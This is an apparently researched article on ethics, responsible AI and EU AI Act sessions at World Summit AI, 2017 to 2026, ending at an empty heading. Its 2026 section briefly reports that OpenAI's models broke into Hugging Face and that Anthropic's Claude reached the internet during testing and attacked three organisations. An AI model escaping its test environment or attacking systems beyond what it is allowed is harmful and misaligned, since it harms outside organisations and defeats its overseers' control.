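# Ethics, responsible AI and EU AI Act sessions at World Summit AI

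## The conference and the making of the EU AI Act, 2017 to 2024

World Summit AI is a commercial conference on artificial intelligence that takes place in or near Amsterdam every October. InspiredMinds!, an events company founded by Sarah Porter, held the first edition in 2017. The conference lasts two days and offers talks, panels, workshops and an exhibition floor, usually with several tracks (themed series of sessions, each on one stage) running at once. The programme has included ethics and bias since the early years. Over the same period the European Union wrote the EU AI Act, its 2024 regulation on AI, which gradually became a subject at the conference too.

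The first edition drew 2,873 people from 72 countries, according to the organiser's count in The Kurzweil Library's *World Summit AI* (2018). World Summit AI now advertises more than 10,000 attendees, 300 speakers and 100 exhibitors. The attendance figures are marketing claims, but the exhibition floor is easier to count. Publique's *WSAI 2023* (2023) reported around 100 booths and more than 80 talks in six streams that year. The summit met in the Gashouder, a former gas holder in the west of Amsterdam, in 2018, and since 2019 it has usually met at Taets Art & Event Park, an old industrial site just outside the city. The 2020 edition moved online because of the pandemic. For 2021, according to the events guide GarysGuide, InspiredMinds! planned a smaller summit for 1,000 people in the Beurs van Berlage, the old stock exchange, with an online broadcast.

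World Summit AI draws a mostly business and technical audience. Its general description of the event mentions policymakers and "ethical experts", but its list of expected job titles, which runs from chief executives and heads of data science to professors, students and software engineers, includes no regulators or campaigners. I amsterdam, the city's promotional site, presents the summit as a place to launch AI products and find start-ups or investors.

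World Summit AI earns money from tickets, exhibition stands and sponsorship. *World Summit Ai Amsterdam 2019* (Jablonski and Schuering, 2020), a write-up by two employees of the German publishing and software group Haufe, gave the ticket price as €1,500 for "two (not complete) days", with generous discounts for teams and students. Startups Magazine's *World Summit AI* listed an early-bird price of €799 for 2025. After the first edition, World Summit AI's page *JOIN THE WORLD’S LEADING AI SUMMIT* offered companies a sales pack and the chance to raise their profile. The consulting firm EY was a headline sponsor in 2025, and some sponsors also send speakers.

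InspiredMinds! has built a city-wide series of events called World AI Week around the summit. World Summit AI counts more than 100 events in the series, most of them in other buildings and many with other hosts. Some of the best-informed discussions of the EU AI Act took place at one of these side events.

### What the Act requires

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state. It bases duties on how risky a use of AI is, and adds separate duties for general-purpose models.

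Article 5 bans the sale or use of AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans scoring people on their social behaviour when this leads to unjustified treatment, predicting crimes from personality profiling alone, and building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. AI may not infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, or sort people by their biometric data to deduce traits such as race or religion. Police may not use live face recognition to identify people in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

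The tier below the bans covers high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is used in an area on the Act's list, such as hiring, credit, education, policing, border control or the courts, or if it is a safety part of a regulated product such as a medical device or a lift. The company that puts the system on the market must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also show before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. The company makes that assessment itself for most uses on the list, but many products need an outside testing body. Organisations that use high-risk systems have lighter duties, which include following the instructions and putting a competent person in charge of oversight. Public bodies and some private ones, including banks that score credit, must also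 assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

The Act's transparency duties also apply to ordinary products. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, developers must mark synthetic text, images and sound in a machine-readable way, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many different tasks and include large language models. Providers must document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

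National and European bodies share enforcement. As Ulbrich (2024) explained in a presentation for the EU's network of digital innovation hubs, national authorities police AI systems through market surveillance, the system already used for unsafe products. The AI Office, a directorate of the European Commission that started work in June 2024, oversees general-purpose models. A board of member states coordinates, a scientific panel gives technical advice, and an advisory forum collects the views of companies and civil society.

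The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For misleading the authorities, it is €7.5 million or 1%. In national cases, the maximum for smaller companies is the lower of the two amounts.

The duties were to arrive in stages. Ulbrich gave the dates below, though the EU later changed parts of the timetable.

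| Date in the original timetable | What was to begin |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force, with no duties on companies yet |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty on organisations to give staff a basic understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, the governance bodies and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules: high-risk systems in the listed areas, transparency duties, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
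| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems that are part of regulated products |

### Ethics before there was a law

Qwoted, a service that puts journalists in touch with experts, lists 59 speakers for the first summit, in October 2017, but gives no session titles. Only about five of them worked mainly on the ethics or governance of AI: Joanna Bryson, then at Princeton's centre for technology policy; Kay Firth-Butterfield of AI-Austin; Irakli Beridze of the United Nations institute for crime and justice research; Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation and the Partnership on AI, a body that technology companies had set up to develop good practice; and Arnoud Cohen Stuart, head of business ethics at ING, a Dutch bank that also sponsored the event. Other speakers included machine-learning directors from Amazon and Alibaba and the head of e-commerce at Domino's Pizza.

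In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from universities, companies and civil society, and asked it to write ethics guidelines. That October the summit held a panel titled "Bias and inclusion – what are the ethics of AI?". Electronic Specifier's *Humans and AI working together at the World Summit AI 2018* (2018) names two panellists: Francesca Rossi, who led work on AI ethics at IBM, and Amandeep Singh Gill, who was helping to run a UN panel on digital cooperation. Governance at this stage mostly meant voluntary good practice. The organisers' main announcement that year was AI Commons, a project for sharing AI-based solutions to global problems. It was also meant to promote guidelines from engineers' associations, industry groups and the Partnership on AI.

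The expert group also gave the summit its most lasting connection to European policy. Three of its Dutch members, Catelijne Muller, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Virginia Dignum, founded ALLAI, a non-profit that works for what it calls responsible AI. Companies usually use that phrase for their policies and tools for making AI fair, transparent, safe and accountable, but ALLAI also wanted consumers, unions, schools and hospitals to have a say. Muller reported in *ALLAI officially launched at WorldSummit AI* that the launch took place on the summit's main stage on "Thursday October 10th", but she gave no year. October 10th was a Thursday in 2019, but ALLAI was already publishing that March and held its own conference three days before that Thursday, so the launch almost certainly took place at the 2018 summit and the weekday is a mistake.

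The expert group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. They set seven non-binding requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and accountability, several of which later became binding duties for high-risk systems. Six months later, the summit gave ethics its own track, "Transparent, unbiased and fair AI". The track's description, which Jablonski and Schuering copied out, offered companies practical ways to build ethics into their products and a chance to see "what responsible AI looks like in practice".

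The titles in World Summit AI's *Sessions Archive* (2019), posted in July of that year without speakers, have a similar practical bent:

- "Who owns AI? Accountability for stakeholders inside and outside your organisation"
- "Data and bias: building trust with your employees and your customers"
- "What makes us human makes us also AI (ir)Responsible"

World Summit AI's archive also lists a talk on explainability and responsibility, "from principles to engineering", and a panel on how to create a national AI strategy. The talk's subject is close to the problem that the guidelines had left open, since engineers cannot tell from a list of principles what to build. It is unclear from the titles whether any speaker mentioned the guidelines. Jablonski and Schuering counted "much about responsibility and AI" among the good points of the 2019 edition. They also found many talks "somewhat 'philosophical'",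 roughly saying that somebody ought to do something, and thought the 20-minute slots made some speakers skip the details. A speaker can hardly work through a method for finding bias in that time.

The online edition of 14 October 2020 is better documented. *Episode IV*, InspiredMinds!'s programme for the day, lists a slot for Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, on how human error leads to algorithmic bias. Wendell Wallach of Yale, Anja Kaspersen, formerly of the World Economic Forum, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall discussed "Who owns data? International governance in a complex ecosystem". Another panel treated diversity as a "business imperative". Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute and a critic of the large technology companies, had a 45-minute interview about *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary on social media; talks usually had less than half that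 time. ALLAI used a panel to launch a project on the responsible use of AI against Covid-19, with the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha among the speakers. The Commission had proposed binding rules for high-risk uses in a February white paper, but no session had European legislation in its title.

### The proposal reaches the main stage

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the summit took it up that October. According to ALLAI's *WorldSummitAI*, an advance notice, the second day was to open with a panel that ALLAI co-hosted, "The European AI Act – Does it live up to its promise?". Its five members were

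- Paul Nemitz, principal adviser at the European Commission
- Iban García del Blanco, member of the European Parliament
- Mario Guglielmetti, legal expert at the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog
- Virginia Dignum, by then a former member of the expert group
- Catelijne Muller, president of ALLAI and rapporteur on AI for the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, unions and other groups.

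Nobody on the panel represented a company, which is unusual for a headline slot at a trade event. The panel does not appear in World Summit AI's *Programme 2021*, but that is a draft with many unconfirmed speakers, so the omission means little.

ALLAI set the panel five questions, and four of them turned out to be points of real disagreement in the years of negotiations over the Act. The first was what counts as AI. The proposal relied on a list of programming techniques broad enough to worry people who used ordinary statistics, and the final Act replaced it with a definition based on systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The second was whether the ban on biometric recognition went far enough. Guglielmetti's office had called in June 2021 for a general ban in public spaces, but the final text still allows police exceptions. The third was about social scoring, which the proposal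 banned only for public authorities and the final Act also bans for private companies. The fourth was whether "high-risk" was the right approach at all. Lawmakers kept the category but exempted some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk. The fifth question was what would happen next.

The organiser's own draft still dealt with the pandemic. Its ethics panel asked "Does AI in a crisis need ethics with urgency?", meaning how to keep new tools safe when hospitals and governments want them immediately. The list of speakers included Gill, Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute, Ivana Bartoletti of Deloitte and Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics. "Data and bias: building trust with your employees and your customers" also returned under the same title as in 2019, this time as a workshop.

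For 2022 to 2024, the evidence about the summit's own stages consists of a press release, a visitor's report and a city listing. None is a full programme, so they may well omit sessions on the Act. The press release, Holland FinTech's *World AI Summit will gather the major players in Artificial intelligence* (2022), promoted a session on AI sentience "and the dangers of hype" and others on pandemics and blockchain. Rossi was back among the speakers, as was Renée Cummings, an AI ethicist at the University of Virginia, but none of the highlighted sessions was about the Act. In 2023 generative AI dominated the theme, "AI on the Brink", and Publique reported discussions of the Act without naming a session or a speaker. The October 2024 summit came two months after the Act took effect. I amsterdam's listing, *World Summit AI 2024*, focused on generative AI and on the experts who had called for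 a pause in giant AI experiments.

### ALLAI's conferences at World AI Week

ALLAI's Responsible AI Conference is a separate event. ALLAI reports that the first, on 7 October 2019, had 100 attendees and 10 speakers. It covered facial recognition, work and the expert group's guidelines. The conference opened World AI Week that year and again in 2022, 2023 and 2024, when it was held in the Lab42 building at Amsterdam Science Park.

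In 2022 the member states and Parliament were still working out their positions on the proposal. ALLAI invited Kim van Sparrentak, who followed the bill for the Greens in Parliament, and Irina Orssich, who led the Commission's AI team and whom ALLAI credits as a co-author of the Act. Joachim Bühler joined the panel for the German association of technical inspection companies, whose members had a business interest in how much outside testing the law would require. The 2023 conference fell during the final negotiations, and ALLAI asked what each side wanted and what the outcome might be. After Muller's welcome, Brando Benifei, one of the two members steering the bill through Parliament, gave a short address on the Act. Orssich then spoke with Pamela Wille of Germany's environment and consumer protection ministry and Juraj Čorba of Slovakia's ministry for digital affairs. A separate panel discussed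 foundation models, the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT. How to regulate them became one of the hardest disputes of the autumn, and negotiators settled it only in the political agreement of December 2023. Parliament approved the text in March 2024, and the member states followed in May.

By the autumn of 2024, negotiations on the Act had ended, and ALLAI gave a panel of four people 40 minutes to discuss the question "What does this mean for your organisation". Laura Caroli had been on Parliament's negotiating team as an adviser in Benifei's office, and so knew how the compromises had been reached. Stefan Kulk advised on the oversight of AI and algorithms at the Dutch Data Protection Authority. He was the only panellist from a supervisory body, though member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Muller had helped to write the 2019 guidelines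 as a member of the expert group, and had followed the proposal for the Economic and Social Committee. Maja Fjaestad was an associate professor at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and a former Swedish state secretary for health; ALLAI's description of her mentions no part in drafting or enforcing the Act. World Summit AI's own contribution to the afternoon was a five-minute slot after the last talk, in which Maisie Holder opened World AI Week.

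## The 2025 edition: the responsible AI track and the AI Act sessions

The summit returned to Taets Art & Event Park on 8 and 9 October 2025. By then, the AI Act's bans and its duties for general-purpose models already applied. The rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring tools, were due ten months later, so companies with these tools still had time to prepare and practical advice would have been timely.

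World Summit AI published a full programme with speakers and abstracts for nearly every session. The abstracts show only what the organisers announced and don't record what was said on stage. World Summit AI's *Speaker Presentations* (2025) includes slides from speakers who gave permission, but none for the talk on the Act or the two main-stage panels on safety. *World Summit AI 2025* (2025), a short blog post by Vultr, a participating cloud company, describes some of the discussions without naming speakers.

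### The Responsible AI & Governance track

The track ran on Wednesday afternoon and Thursday morning. Sessions on education and finance filled the other two blocks on the same stage. "Accelerating AI Adoption" had its own stage for both days. The eight sessions on responsible AI and governance lasted 200 minutes in total.

| Session (titles shortened) | Minutes | Speakers, without chairs and moderators |
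|---|---|---|
| AI and defence | 20 | Sofie Berns, Dutch Ministry of Defence |
| Designing human-centric AI | 40 | Marc Mathieu, Rogue Ventures AI; Sasha Rubel, AWS; TJ Sizemore, ASICS; Monika Tomczak-Górlikowska, Prosus |
| How to invest in trustworthy AI | 20 | Vanessa Butera, European Investment Bank; Catelijne Muller, ALLAI |
| From ethics to engineering | 20 | Robbie Jerrom, Red Hat |
| ClimateGPT and public good AI | 20 | Daniel Erasmus, ClimateGPT |
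| How to implement the EU AI Act | 20 | Sean Musch, AI & Partners |
| Building golden datasets with the Global South | 20 | Payal Arora, Utrecht University |
| Inside the sovereign LLM race | 40 | Barbara Cresti, Stratedge; Detlev Knierim, Red Hat; Magnus Sahlgren, AI Sweden |

Nine of the 14 speakers worked for companies or consultancies. The other five worked for a ministry, a public bank, a non-profit, a university and Sweden's national centre for applied AI. The count includes each speaker once, under the employer listed in the programme, and excludes people who only chaired or moderated. Musch is included because he gave a talk as well as chairing the track; without him, the count would be eight of 13.

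None of the 14 worked for a body that enforces the Act on companies, such as the AI Office or a national market surveillance authority, and the rest of the programme lists nobody from one. Company speakers such as Tomczak-Górlikowska, who was head of privacy, digital and regulatory matters at the technology investor Prosus, may well know the law in detail, but they could not have told the audience what a supervisor would check first, or how strictly.

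The panel on human-centric AI was the most corporate session in the track, because even its moderator, Sascha Brodsky of IBM, worked for a company. Its abstract covered well-being, trust, inclusive design and "ethical UX" (the ethics of how a product treats its users). It did not mention human oversight, which would have fitted the subject and which the Act requires for high-risk systems.

According to her abstract, Berns was to discuss how armed forces use AI and what rules, if any, should govern it in war. The Act does not cover this subject because it exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. Jerrom's title, "From ethics to engineering", resembled that of a 2019 talk, "from principles to engineering". He planned to address whether engineers should build a system as well as whether they can.

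Muller had worked on European AI policy since 2018 and was probably better placed than anyone else in the track to explain what lawmakers had meant by the Act, but the organisers put her in a 20-minute conversation about financing trustworthy AI, where regulation came up as an incentive for investors. Vultr reports that the European Investment Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, called for coordinated governance and cross-border funding. Its post also describes a debate on whether European countries should build their own large language models or cooperate on EU-wide ones, a question close to the subject of the track's last panel.

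### "How to implement the EU AI Act"

Musch's talk was the only session with the Act in its title, and no abstract in the programme mentioned the law by name. He had 20 minutes on Thursday morning, when eight other sessions were also starting. The programme gives only his name and the title, so the content of the talk is unknown, though his business gives some idea of what he might have covered.

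Musch spent five years as an accountant for technology companies and has advised multinationals on AI rules, according to The AI Summit London's *Sean Musch*, a speaker biography. He founded AI & Partners, which B2B Marketing Expo's *AI & Partners* describes as an Amsterdam firm dating from 2021. It sells software and advice for complying with the Act. The main product scans a client's computer systems for AI, makes an inventory and monitors what it finds. Legaltech Hub's *AI & Partners* also lists

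- a check for systems that the Act might ban or class as high-risk
- assessments of how the Act affects a client's business, with a plan for compliance
- reviews that prepare a client for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which leads to a certificate for the way a company manages AI
- help with internal policies, and staff training.

The firm has a commercial link with IBM, which also promoted AI governance at the summit. *AI & Partners B.V*, an entry in IBM's partner directory, shows that the firm is allowed to resell watsonx.governance, which IBM demonstrated at its own workshop that week. The entry has no date, so the arrangement may be newer than the talk.

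A firm like this earns money because the Act exists, so it has little reason to belittle the Act or want it repealed, but it does have a reason to present compliance as urgent and as something software can largely handle. An inventory of AI systems is a sensible first step, since a company cannot classify systems it does not know it has. But software is much less help in deciding whether a recruiter has the time and authority to overrule a ranking of job applicants.

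Even a speaker with no product to sell would have struggled to deliver on the title, because in October 2025 the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and the technical standards detailing the requirements were unfinished. A speaker could explain the tiers and the dates in 20 minutes, but could hardly settle a difficult case, such as a tool that only sorts CVs into folders for a human to read.

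The Act's fines apparently came up in other sessions. In a passage on business leaders who do not understand AI, Vultr mentions the risk of losing "up to 7% of revenue to regulatory penalties". It does not name the law, but the figure matches the Act's maximum fine for banned practices. That maximum is a poor guide to what an ordinary company risks if its documentation is late.

### Two panels on the main stage

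"Guardians of Tomorrow" had the better slot of the two safety panels, with 40 minutes on the first morning before the parallel tracks began. It came soon after an opening talk by Karen Hao, a journalist critical of the large AI companies. The journalist Isabelle Kumar moderated. The panellists were Mona de Boer, a partner at PwC Netherlands who led the consulting firm's work on the Act in Europe, the Middle East and Africa; Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington; and Wendell Wallach, the ethicist who had been on the 2020 programme.

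Nobody on the panel worked for an AI developer, so the discussion could have been critical, but its announced subject was very broad. The panel was to explore how countries, businesses and communities could create lasting safeguards, drawing on international assessments and the new national AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models. Its central question was how to keep AI "on the side of good", an aim hardly anyone would dispute. ALLAI's 2021 panel had addressed specific disputes over the proposed law, on which a legislator, a company and a privacy watchdog could be expected to disagree. De Boer could have focused the 2025 discussion on particular duties, but there is no public record of whether she did.

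PwC also ran a one-hour workshop that morning, in which participants used AI tools to handle a simulated Black Friday crisis and then discussed accountability. The firm sells advice on the topics of both sessions.

The second panel, "Securing the future: AI safety and security in the age of intelligent data", took place on Wednesday afternoon. It dealt with attacks on AI systems, biased or deliberately corrupted data, insecure models and "compliance with evolving regulations". Jeannette Gorzala, head of a firm called AI ACT NOW, moderated. The four panellists were

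- Yaki Faitelson, chief executive of the security company Varonis
- Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London and research director at the Open Data Institute
- Tor Bøe-Lillegraven, head of data management at ING
- Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor.

Faitelson had spoken on the same stage before lunch and argued, according to the talk's abstract, that only AI can defend against AI. His company sells security products, so he had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

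Wiewiórowski was the closest to an AI Act enforcer at the summit, but his powers under the Act cover only the EU's own institutions. His office, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), had sent a legal expert to the 2021 panel. Parisini (2025), in *AI Act Preparedness at EDPS & EUIs*, explained that the EDPS is the only authority that supervises EU institutions, bodies and agencies under the Act, while member states appoint their own authorities. For example, the EDPS would handle a case about Frontex, the EU's border agency, using a banned system, but a Dutch authority would handle the same case about a Dutch employer.

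According to its *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026), the EDPS is the market surveillance authority for AI that EU institutions use, and for certain high-risk systems it is also the notified body, the outside assessor that examines a system before use. It can set up a sandbox, a supervised environment for trying out new systems. Anyone who suspects that an EU institution's AI breaks the Act can complain to the EDPS. Article 100 of the Act lets it fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a banned practice, far below the maximum for a company. The EDPS (2026) told members of the European Parliament that it still oversees how these institutions handle personal data when they develop or use AI.

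So Wiewiórowski could speak with authority about data protection and AI in public bodies, but not about how the supervisor of a bank or a software company would apply the Act.

The panels on security, human-centric AI and the global digital divide all ran from 14:25 to 15:05 on Wednesday, so people who came for the ethics also had to choose between sessions.

### Company policies, certificates and risk scores

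Voluntary measures got far more time than the law. Four sessions on company policies, certificates and governance tools lasted 130 minutes in total, while Musch's talk on the Act lasted 20 minutes. The four sessions were outside the responsible AI track, either in other tracks or among the workshops.

At the Financial Times session, Andi 曹-McAleer, the newspaper group's head of data and AI governance, and David Stephenson of the University of Amsterdam were to explain how the group had written its policy on ethical and trustworthy AI "bottom-up", with several departments involved. The stated motive was to keep readers' trust, which is a commercial motive but can lead a company to do more than the law requires. Under the Act, for example, a publisher need not label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, but a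 newspaper can decide to tell its readers anyway. The weakness of such a policy is that the newspaper can change it, and no outside authority enforces it.

Jon Labrador, director of conformity assessment at the IEEE, the engineers' association, presented CertifAIEd, a programme that certifies professionals and products against ethical criteria such as transparency, fairness and accountability. The 2018 summit had promoted guidelines from engineers' associations, and now one of these associations offered a way to assess companies on ethics. An outside assessment is worth more than a company's own assurance, but Labrador was responsible for running the programme, so he was hardly an independent judge of its "impact", the subject of his talk. The talk ran at the same time as the Financial Times session and Muller's conversation about investment.

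The longest of the four was "Compliance as a competitive advantage", an hour-long workshop by BSI, Britain's national standards body, and Miro, a software company known for its online whiteboard. Martins Onwuka of BSI and two Miro managers were to describe how BSI had certified Miro under ISO/IEC 42001. The abstract mentions practical tasks such as assigning roles, keeping change logs and setting up monitoring. According to the abstract, a certificate also speeds up procurement and shortens customers' checks before buying.

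ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. A "management system" here means an organisation's policies, responsibilities and routines. To get a certificate, a company has to show an outside auditor that it

- has a policy on AI and people responsible for it
- assesses the risks of its AI and the effects on people
- keeps records, monitors its systems and audits itself
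- corrects problems and improves its procedures.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation, whereas the AI Act's main requirements apply to each high-risk system. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. An auditor may find that the company has a sound procedure for assessing bias and certify the company. The company must still show that the software meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, then sign an EU declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the product. The certificate can help because much of the evidence overlaps, but it doesn't replace any of these steps.

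Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 did not have that status in October 2025. Accreditation to certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001 is also separate from designation as a notified body under the Act. In *Building trust in AI* (2025), BSI reported that it had the accreditation but was still seeking the designation.

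"Compliance" in the workshop's title therefore meant mainly compliance with a voluntary standard. The abstract distinguished regulation from AI Verified, another voluntary assessment on the agenda. AI Verified checks individual systems for robustness, bias, transparency and data quality, whether or not they are high-risk. That wider reach is an advantage, because most uses of an online whiteboard would probably fall outside the high-risk tier. It also benefits BSI commercially, since BSI sells certification and training.

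IBM's half-hour workshop, "What is your AI risk score?", dealt mostly with risks to the company that uses an AI system, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, such as a hiring system wrongly rejecting an applicant. The two overlap when personal data leaks, but a secure system can still discriminate. The workshop's abstract named security, compliance and accuracy as the main concerns, along with "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. It cited a figure that 84% of chief executives see cybersecurity, privacy and accuracy as barriers to adopting generative AI. Four IBM employees, one of them a sales leader, ran the workshop, which included a demonstration of the company's governance and security products on a system built with GPT-5.

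### Bias, data and language

The sessions on bias dealt more with who loses out. Payal Arora, a professor at Utrecht University, spoke in the responsible AI track about building "golden datasets", carefully checked examples that developers use to train or test a model. According to her abstract, most training data reflects the priorities of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, although 90% of young people live elsewhere. She was to give practical advice, based on projects with Adobe, Google and public funders, on how to produce data at scale that still fits local cultures.

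Research on training data supports her starting point. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), an audit of public datasets, found that organisations in Africa and South America had created less than 0.2% of the material in each of the three media. The audit also calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country contributes equally and 1 when a single country contributes everything. It was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. These figures are based on where the datasets' makers are, so Swahili text collected by an American organisation counts as American. But the makers decide what to collect and what counts as a correct answer, which is close to Arora's concern.

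The Act deals with only part of this problem. Data for a high-risk system must suit the place where the system will be used and the people it will be used on, so a hiring tool for the Dutch market must work for Dutch applicants, including minorities. The requirement does little to help a farmer in Kenya who gets bad advice from a chatbot in Swahili.

Hannah Claus, a doctoral student at Cambridge, took a more political view in "Beyond English: Decolonising LLMs for global justice", a talk in the "AI for Humanity" track. In her abstract, she traces the dominance of English and a few other languages in large language models to the history of colonisation, and warns that misinterpretation can endanger lives in healthcare or migration. Claus grew up with Amharic, German and English, and teaches workshops on AI bias in Ethiopia. In *Why AI needs to be inclusive* (2024), a profile published by her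 scholarship programme, Gates Cambridge, she said that society "cannot just rely on the developers" to build ethical AI.

There is good evidence for the language gap, but its cause is harder to establish. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025), which argues along similar lines to Claus, compares Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, to Icelandic, with about 320,000. Icelandic has a large online presence for its size, while Javanese barely appears on the platforms that supply training data. Colonial rule may partly explain the difference, but Iceland's wealth, near-universal internet access and public support for its language may also contribute. The comparison cannot separate these possible causes, which are also related, since colonial rule affected which countries became rich.

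Arora and Claus seem to disagree about the remedy. Arora works with large technology companies, and in World Summit AI's *Reimagining AI for the Majority World* (2025) she said she had founded her Inclusive AI Lab with Adobe's head of AI research. She also wanted an independent non-profit to promote good practice and monitor bad practice. Claus argues in the abstract for the session against "retrofitting dominant systems" and for technology that communities control themselves. Arora's approach can reach many people quickly through products they already use, but the companies keep control of those products. Communities that build their own models would have more say over them, if they could find the money and computing power.

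A later study suggests that better data alone will not be enough. CHIA (2026), Cambridge's centre for human-inspired AI, reported that 597 languages in Africa and Asia had solid data foundations but fewer than three AI models each. The researchers attributed this largely to a lack of targeted investment, often because a language has little prestige. If they are right, these languages need funding for models as well as datasets. The researchers work at the Language Technology Lab, where Claus is also a student according to Tombolo Research's *AI Beyond the Hype with Hannah Claus*, so the study is not entirely independent of her.

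## The 2026 edition: from responsible AI to sovereign AI

World Summit AI marked its tenth anniversary on 7 and 8 October 2026. In the year since the previous edition, the EU had postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which affect many ordinary companies. The Commission had also gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, but those apply to only a small number of developers. So compliance had probably become less urgent for most businesses in the audience.

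### The law in October 2026

The new timetable came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and the Commission wanted to delay the rules until the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which they agreed on in May 2026. They also agreed to ban, from December 2026, AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

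| Rules | Position on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original bans | In force since February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | In force since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of synthetic content | In force since August 2026, but tools already on sale by then had until 2 December |
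| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | Start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Start moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able, through the AI Office, to demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model, test the model and order the provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine the provider or take the model off the EU market.

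Two incidents that summer could lead to a first enforcement case. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Six days after the summit closed, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had sent them requests in October for more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

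Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase to mean a planned trial outside the laboratory, and neither company had planned for its agents to attack anyone. Bloomberg's sources, whom Stanciuc cites, suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument would be easier to make about a model already on sale in the EU, because the Act's duties on systemic risk would then apply.

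On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

### A new track

World Summit AI (2026) announced a Sovereign AI track in February. Sovereign AI means a country's or region's control over the computing power, data, models and rules its AI depends on. The organiser cited growing geopolitical instability and increasing concern about AI-related risk as reasons for the track. On its page about the track, *SOVEREIGN AI*, it said countries had spent 2025 working on strategies to avoid relying entirely on foreign platforms and vendors, and asked what the "end goal" of sovereignty was. It aimed the track at policymakers, governments, researchers, large companies and infrastructure leaders.

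By the end of May the programme had eight tracks, according to World Summit AI's *The Tracks*. Two were the main stage and the Sovereign AI Forum, and the other six were for business adoption, start-ups and investors, building AI, research labs, media, and workshops. None had responsible AI or governance in its name. Only two track descriptions mentioned ethics. The main stage's included "ethical dialogues", and the research track's listed "ethical AI" among its subjects.

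World Summit AI may not have dropped the responsible AI track. After the event, World Summit AI's *The world's leading AI summit* advertised ten tracks without naming them, so the organiser may have added a governance track over the summer, or the figure may refer to 2027. Three speakers, from the retailer Decathlon and the technology firms Atos and Kainos, still had "responsible AI" in their job titles.

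The relationship between the two themes changed, at least in the organiser's marketing. In 2025 a panel on sovereign language models was the last session of the responsible AI track. In 2026 World Summit AI gave the tag "Sovereign AI" to a blog post about who is accountable when AI agents move money or change prices with little human oversight. It gave the same tag to an interview with Daniel Eriksson, who runs the administration of Meta's Oversight Board, the body that reviews the company's content decisions. He discussed chatbots that refuse requests without explanation and safeguards that ignore cultural differences, subjects that would have fitted easily into the responsible AI track. The tags may only show what the organiser thought would attract readers.

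Other event organisers also took up sovereignty in 2026, so World Summit AI was following a trend in policy debates as much as setting one. London Tech Week's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) was a June panel on whether Europe could achieve AI independence. Forum Global's *The International AI Summit 26* (2026), a conference in Brussels that December, included sovereignty in its theme.

### The policy speakers

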